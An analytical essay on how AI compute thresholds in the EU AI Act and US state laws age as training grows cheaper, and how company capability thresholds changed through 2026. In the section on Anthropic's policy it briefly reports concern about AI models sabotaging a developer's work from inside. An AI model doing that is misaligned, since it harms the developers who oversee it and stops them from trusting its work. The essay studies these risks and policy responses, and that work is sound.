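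| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Legislature | Yearly report from 2029 | Not specified | No |

The tenfold rise in the Commission's lower threshold appears to be the only change to a compute figure in these rules so far. It took less than three months, from the opening of the consultation in April 2025 to the final text in July. The Commission could act alone because the guidelines are not binding and no developer yet had duties that depended on the old figure.

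The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that it can adopt without a new law. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to block it and can extend that to six. This is much quicker than amending the Act. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when that is. The clause has no deadline, like HHS's 2010 promise to review its DNA guidance.

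Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were about to pass that threshold. If the purpose is to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as the 2025 study for the Commission's research centre recommended, the threshold was already becoming too low. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), but the regulation's stated aim was to simplify how the Act works in practice.

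The Commission's hesitation is reasonable. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. A developer that has planned a training run for months around one threshold would not want a different one in force when the model is ready. But the threshold can change without making the rules unpredictable, as long as developers get advance notice. They could plan around a yearly revision date more easily than around a power that the Commission might use at any time.

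State clauses, by contrast, set fixed dates for review but give the reviewer no power to act on the result. Under California's, which is the strongest, the state's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must report its recommendations to the legislature, which is free to ignore them. The review covers both the compute threshold and the revenue test, because they are parts of those definitions.

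New York and Illinois require less. Their agencies must report every year on safety incidents and include "recommended updates", if any, to the law, so an agency with nothing to recommend can leave out the thresholds. The New York office can also write regulations to carry out the law, including extra reporting requirements, but a regulation probably could not replace the 10^26 threshold because it is in the statute. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3312, would have directed a state department to review the definitions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*. It went back to a committee in May 2026, and the state enacted SB 315 without that duty.

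By the time the first New York report comes out in January 2028, the 10^26 figure will be more than four years old. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. The revenue test should keep the number of companies with full duties much lower than the number of models, since a large company usually trains several.

The review clauses also give little help to an official who wants to lower a threshold. California's department must keep the definition fitted to models "at the frontier" of AI development, and Europe's threshold must reflect the state of the art. Under the Commission's guidelines, what counts as high-impact capabilities will change as models improve. All of this points towards raising the thresholds as the leading companies use more compute. *The Closing Window* recommends lowering them when methods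 improve, which would mean covering models that have fallen behind the leaders but can do what alarmed people a few years earlier.

Europe's power to designate individual models does not fully solve this, because designation also involves comparing a model with the most advanced ones, although the Commission can consider how widely people use the model too. California's legislature left the problem for later, acknowledging in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

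## How fast does the same AI capability get cheaper, and what does that do to compute thresholds?

How soon California will need that additional legislation depends partly on how quickly smaller developers can reproduce what the leading models do now. A developer pays to train a model once, and whoever runs the finished model pays for computation every time. Compute thresholds count only the computation used in training, but many of the most quoted figures on cheap AI are for the cost of running a model. These include the 13-fold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published in September 2026.

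### The compute needed for training

By the usual estimate of algorithmic efficiency, developers need about a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same performance. The estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports it as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

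Studies of newer models find faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score and estimates how much extra compute and better methods each raise it. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, and a year of better methods at fixed compute adds 0.297 points. A year of better methods therefore raises the score as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Estimates of this multiplier for three families of models ranged from 1 to 50, and the central figure for the most advanced models alone was about 9.

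Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he found the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, and drew a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on his weighted average. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

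In February 2026, Ho reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was a tenfold fall each year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the same month, gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

The estimates vary so much mainly because the data are thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly every question on a benchmark right, so few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Comparing just two models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, a year would bring a 244-million-fold improvement. Ho's 2024 paper also assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any one time, and the researcher Parker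 Whitfill has argued that this could have made its rate as much as nine times too fast.

Developers may also benefit unequally from efficiency gains, depending on where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs at several scales. The design behind today's language models was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023. If so, a developer with a small budget benefits much less than the averages suggest, and abilities drop below a compute threshold more slowly. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the analysis extrapolates to 10^23. Ho thinks that better training data, some of it generated by larger models,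 explains much of the remaining progress.

Progress may also have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, examines figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The models' error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods reduce this error, so the change doesn't translate directly into an efficiency rate. But it is a reason to suspect that rates based on older models are too low.

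### From 10^26 to 10^25

If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log r

At the threefold rate, a tenfold drop in the compute needed takes 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. An ability that a model first reached with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three state laws, would then need 10^25, the European threshold. At Ho's tenfold rate, the drop would take one year.

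| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | FLOP needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 paper | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 8 × 10^20 |

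(The last figure in the table is arithmetic, not a forecast. Nobody has shown that a trend this steep can last three years.)

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is for the price of running a model, so using it in the formula would mix up the two costs. The result, about 11 months, would look plausible next to the others.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 3 used exactly that much, then at the tenfold rate a developer could have matched it with 10^25 FLOP in February 2026 and will need only 10^24 in February 2027, well below the thresholds for the strictest duties in Europe and for any duties in the three states. At the threefold rate, the compute needed falls to 10^25 only in spring 2027. This matters only if a model like Grok 3 is dangerous, which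 can't be determined from a compute figure.

The number of chips needed to train a given ability falls at the same rate, so regulators have to monitor more and more of the world's computing to catch it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a training run that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later at the threefold rate. If the trends continued, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP, or about 26,000 H100s for three months, would take one H100 for three months after about nine years at the threefold rate, or four and a half at the tenfold rate. Both figures extend the trends far beyond the data, but they give a sense of when *The Closing Window* might be right that governing AI through compute stops being feasible.

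### Bigger budgets carry more models over the line

While the compute needed for a given ability falls, the largest developers keep using more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. So an unchanged threshold also covers more models each year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a median forecast of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81.

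Epoch AI made the projection that Crowell & Moring cite, of over 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. It first projects each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will use the same fractions of that maximum as in the past, and counts how many pass the threshold. Its figures imply a little over 100 models at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. The 2030 count is highly uncertain. It is 61 if investment levels off after the data centres already under construction, and 528 if the largest cluster of chips costs $1 trillion by then.

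These counts are probably too low in one respect, because they include only notable models, such as those that many researchers cite, and count a model and its later versions once. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and it considered 156 of them notable.

The forecasts could also be too high, since both date from spring 2025 and assume that each generation of leading models uses much more training compute. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ho wrote in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. However, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although that pays for running models as well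 as training them. Newer counts of models above either threshold are hard to find, so people outside the companies can't easily check the forecasts.

At these rates, a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have to rise about fivefold a year, in step with the largest training runs, while one meant to mark a fixed ability would have to fall threefold to tenfold a year. After two years they would differ by a factor of 225 to 2,500, so no single number could come close to serving both purposes for long. A threshold set relative to the largest run would cover a much steadier number of models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest.

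### Why the leaders meet new dangers first

Heim, with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, argued that cheaper training helps all developers, not just small ones, so the best-funded developers stay ahead.

Suppose training methods become ten times as efficient. A developer with 10^25 FLOP can now train a model that used to require 10^26, so more organisations have access to that model's abilities. But the leading developer, with 10^26 FLOP, can now train a model that would have required 10^27, which may be able to do things no earlier model could. New dangers should therefore appear first in the models of a few rich companies and become widespread later.

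This supports having a high compute threshold. If regulators and the public learn of a new danger from the companies that reach it first, they have some time to prepare before many others can reproduce it. If better methods help most at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, the leaders' advantage may be even greater.

The argument is weaker as a reason to leave thresholds alone, because the ability doesn't become less dangerous as it spreads from the leader to everyone else. The leader's head start helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to repair software or improve defences. A leader can also hide what it finds or fail to notice it. And a company that leads because of a better idea rather than a bigger budget could develop a dangerous new ability with less compute than the threshold, although so far the newest abilities have mostly come from developers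 with a great deal of compute.

### The price of running a model

The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did it for four hundredths of a cent, 725 times less. For comparison, the price of gene-length DNA fell by roughly a third a year between 2003 and 2017.

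Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. If training costs follow a similar pattern, constant rates like those in the table above would understate the early fall and overstate the later one.

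Other measurements of price give different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark level falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while the quality-adjusted price roughly halved. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which uses more text for each task.

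These results are compatible. Zhu measures what buyers in the whole market pay, and many buyers choose the newest models for harder work. Roodman and Bye measure the least anybody could pay for an ability that already exists. Their question is closer to the one a safety rule has to ask, since a person who wants one particular dangerous ability has no reason to pay for the newest model if an older level will do. Still, a multiple-choice test is a long way from a complete piece of harmful work, which may need many attempts and some checking. The price of that has probably fallen more slowly. (Some of the fall could also be subsidy, as one reader, Nils Lehr, objected under the article.)

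None of this changes a model's training compute, so it doesn't affect whether the model is above or below a compute threshold. A model that was too expensive for most people to use heavily at release has the same legal status when it costs a hundredth as much to use.

### Why training compute says less about ability than it used to

Developers can also partly trade off training compute against running compute. They can use more compute in training so that the finished model needs less to run, or train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of about 10. So when two models fall on either side of a training-compute threshold, the difference in their training totals may mostly reflect how their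 developers divided compute between training and running.

Reasoning models made this trade much more attractive. Ho's review cites an estimate that, on tests such as GPQA, early reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for that gain, because the model's recorded total stays the same. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, but a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first.

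Distillation produces some of the largest savings. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, the language model it learned from, and took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of the ability of a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP using about 3 × 10^24, which is below both Europe's threshold and the states'. Applying a figure from much smaller and older models to today's is risky, but distillation clearly reduces the compute needed.

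Distillation requires a larger model first, so it can reduce the compute needed for an existing ability but can't by itself produce a new one. It therefore helps abilities spread, which fits the claim that leading developers reach them first. Some of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on those developers' spending, because the compute total for the small model leaves out the larger model's training.

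### How long until anyone can run it

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies keep closed models on their own computers. Several groups estimate how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones by finding when a closed model first achieved an open-weight model's score.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and at 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of four months from Epoch AI. These gaps are much shorter than the two years in the first worked example, partly because open-weight developers have large budgets, so they only have to work out how to train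 an ability, not wait for it to become cheap to train.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models of any kind on several measures. Companies with large computing clusters trained these open models and published them, and few of the people who download them could have done the training themselves.

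A compute threshold can therefore apply once to the publisher of such a model, if the training run was large enough, but never to the people who run the model. A model can be capable without a large training run. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, far below the thresholds that trigger the strictest duties, but it scores substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge.

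### Hacking ability in 2026

Among dangerous AI capabilities, hacking had the clearest public record of its spread in 2026. In April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and Anthropic wanted them to secure their software first. In June Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

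On 9 June, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do, as a capability threshold would require, not because of how much compute it had used.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) published that result in October, so the comparison is with closed models from about March or April. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could do everything Mythos Preview could. The gap is two or three months longer than the general gap between open-weight and closed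 models, so open-weight models seem to be catching up more slowly on hacking than on other abilities. Once a model like this is available for download, its developer can't redirect requests to a weaker model or withdraw the copies.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, CyberScoop reported. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

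Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument predicts this pattern, in which the leading developer meets the danger first and others follow within months. But the agency's account gives little sign that attackers were using abilities they lacked before April. Low running costs and ready-made tools explain what it saw at least as well as new abilities would, and a threshold on training compute measures neither cost nor tools. Legislators who want to limit such harm would have to look at who releases models and on what terms, or spend more on the routine security the agency recommends.

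## Do companies' capability thresholds stay current better than compute thresholds?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve AI companies' published rules for restricting a model because of what it can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Three of these companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have revised their rules at least once, so we can see how capability thresholds age.

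Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a capability threshold at AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Because nobody can test for that ability with real weapons, staff use stand-ins such as written questions and harmless laboratory problems. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide what the results mean. For models that have the ability, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model without those filters, and security against theft of the parameters.

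The tests for capability thresholds go out of date faster than the thresholds' wording. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. By summer 2026 models were getting nearly everything right on its best task-based tests of AI research ability, so the scores no longer separated strong models from stronger ones, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Laboratory trials with human volunteers are more realistic but slow. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (February 2026) that more powerful models tend to be available by the time such trials finish.

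Anthropic used to decide when to retest partly by compute. Its 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements. Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to be used in roughly this way. The current policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

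### The wording, and how companies changed it

| Document | Biological threshold | AI research threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, as quoted above | Models able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation |
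| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | The equivalent of "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Help for "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale | A model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who improve AI algorithms |

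Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold most often. Its first policy, from September 2023, had no such threshold. It added one in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into a lower tier, automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, dramatically accelerating AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower tier, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current table of thresholds has no entry-level tier.

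The policy still covers the danger behind that tier, though the timing looks bad. Anthropic had explained in 2025 that it was mainly worried about models sabotaging the company's work from the inside. The current policy has a separate threshold for this, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets.

Anthropic reworded the higher tier twice more in 2026. In April it clarified that a doubling meant AI abilities improving twice as fast, not researchers getting twice as much done. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up the work while overall progress stays constant or slows. Both changes are defensible, and both narrow what could count as crossing the threshold.

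The figures also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 took as its baseline the average growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024, about 35-fold a year, so a doubled pace meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. The 2026 text illustrates the same idea with a baseline of 9-fold and a doubled pace of 81-fold. The newer figures are only an example, but taken literally they would make the threshold much lower.

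Anthropic's higher biological threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can replace the "scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

OpenAI has published two versions of its framework, which has a High level that calls for safeguards and a Critical level above it. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. The 2025 version covers novel threats only at the Critical level, so in that respect OpenAI raised the threshold for High. It also moved AI self-improvement from a broader category for models acting autonomously into its own category.

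Google DeepMind moved one threshold the other way. Its first framework, from May 2024, described a model that could automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". The 2025 version requires only "approximately comparable" costs, which a model would reach sooner. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April and adds tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

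### What the model adds, and compared with when

Most of the biological thresholds are about uplift, the difference between what a person can do with a model and what the same person could do without it. Suppose that in 2023, 10 in 100 beginners can complete a laboratory task with ordinary tools, and 40 in 100 can complete it with a model's help. The uplift is 30 percentage points. By 2026, free tools have improved, and 35 in 100 succeed without the model. With the model, 40 in 100 still succeed, so the uplift has fallen to 5 points. A company that compares its model with whatever is available today could conclude that the model needs no safeguards, even though more beginners can do the task than before.

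A company can prevent this by fixing the date of the comparison, and the three have done so to different degrees.

| Company | Comparison for biology | Comparison for AI research | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No date for known weapons; "the best AI models as of 2023" for novel ones | The fastest sustained progress without much help from AI | Does not promise to meet its own industry-wide standard alone |
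| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | May adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind | No date | Human researchers' costs, no date | Adoption may depend on what others do |

Fixing the baseline at one date has drawbacks too. Nobody can recruit volunteers in 2026 who have used only the tools of 2021, so the comparison group becomes more artificial every year. Eventually almost every model will beat the old baseline, and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. And if the same help is free elsewhere, filters on one company's model prevent little harm.

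That last objection is the best argument for a moving baseline, but it concerns whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A company can make that argument openly after measuring the danger against a baseline from a fixed date. If the company builds the argument into the threshold instead, outsiders see only that the model did not cross it.

Clauses about rivals raise the same problem, but they loosen the safeguards rather than the threshold. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's clause is broader. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits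 it to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety.

Anthropic defends this by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others go on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none will stop.

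Anthropic's current policy contains a partial remedy. The company must report absolute risk, meaning the risk left after its safeguards, even when its own contribution is small. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that small contribution, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report. These rules at least make the company consider the size of the danger when it decides what to do.

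### Cost, number of users and open release

Compute thresholds went out of date because costs fell, so it matters whether companies' thresholds take account of falling costs. Some do, mainly for AI research. Anthropic's test is whether models could replace its research staff "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. If a model could do all the work today at 20 times what the staff cost, its price would have to fall fourfold to meet that test. At the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured on benchmarks, that would take between six and seven months, though research is much harder to price than a benchmark question, so the real figure could be very different. The model would cross the threshold once it became cheap enough, without any amendment to the threshold.

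The biological thresholds have no such test. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted "lowering costs" among the ways a model could make catastrophic misuse more likely, but the company's current threshold depends only on how much help a model gives. OpenAI comes closest, because its criteria for choosing which dangers to track require that people could not have achieved the harm with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". These criteria affect which categories are in the framework, but not when a given model crosses a threshold.

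None of the thresholds in the table of wording mentions how many people use a model. They do specify how skilled the user needs to be, which is a rough guide to how many people could misuse it. Anthropic considered numbers more directly in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security standard, which goes with the biological threshold, would not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the filters than through theft.

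The thresholds also don't account for open release, although filters and account checks are no use once people can download a model. Setting the same capability threshold for open-weight and closed models therefore gives an open-weight developer less room for error, and a company could reasonably set a lower one for models it plans to publish.

### Acting before the tests are conclusive

Companies have usually applied safeguards before anyone had shown that a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. A month later, OpenAI warned that its next models would probably reach its High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High without definite evidence that it had reached that level.

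On 7 August 2026 OpenAI did the same at its top level, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, was Critical for hacking. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary critical of the framework, had pointed out when the framework was published in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its response to the Critical level.

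Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability takes less evidence than showing that a model has it, so in practice these companies have applied a stricter rule to misuse than the one they wrote down. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, where a developer at 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no reason to behave as if it had reached 10^26. But outsiders cannot tell how much doubt is enough to trigger the stricter rule. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

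Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that the safeguard works. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. As a result, the company judged chemical and biological risk to be higher than it had earlier assessed.

### November 2026

The AI research threshold has had the hardest test so far. METR began questioning Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, when it concluded that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research (METR 2026). One reason was that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

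Anthropic wrote in its public August Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version, which METR read, was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its review of the report (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

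METR's staff also spent eleven weeks, until 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. On 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

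A threshold of two therefore falls in the middle of the plausible range. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent in estimates of training compute, while the choice of method alone changes METR's estimate by more than a factor of two. The baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic's rule compares current progress with progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, progress in METR's comparison period was too fast to serve as that baseline, and the true multiple is higher than 1.9.

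Outsiders also can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and state its main conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argued the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

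On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it said it had met it, citing how fast its work was advancing overall and what it expected later models to do, not anything it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since it counts progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with that model, is dated the day before that second statement. In the card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

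Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers "highly capable" models, and its commitments to delay development also apply to such models. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. Read literally, this means the company has met the threshold but does not yet have a model that triggers either duty. Anthropic's declaration that it has met the threshold does bring forward its plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and regular outside review, though it describes most of these plans as goals.

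An expectation clause is still useful in a rule about a fast-moving technology. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before the evidence was conclusive, and a company that waited for a clear measurement might have waited another two or three model generations.

### Who can change the documents

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has published nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. OpenAI has published two, 16 months apart. Its leadership makes the final decision on changes after advice from an internal safety group. No legislature has yet changed a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and HHS did not revise its DNA synthesis screening guidance for thirteen years.

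Companies' thresholds are easier to keep current than compute thresholds, and they are closer to the danger. But the companies that can update these thresholds in a few weeks are also the ones the thresholds are supposed to restrain. Anthropic excluded insiders from its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before that standard first took effect. Not every revision favours the company, since in April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Outsiders therefore have to read each change to know whether it favours the company.

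In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold, even if the written definition says otherwise. He would prefer that companies follow their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. The 2026 record partly fits both predictions. Anthropic dropped the entry-level tier when it became hard to rule out that a model had reached it, but still wrote a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, which is much of what crossing that tier would have required.

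California's law adds a small outside check. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but no state official can reject the change.

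## How could AI thresholds be kept current, and what does the DNA record say about each way?

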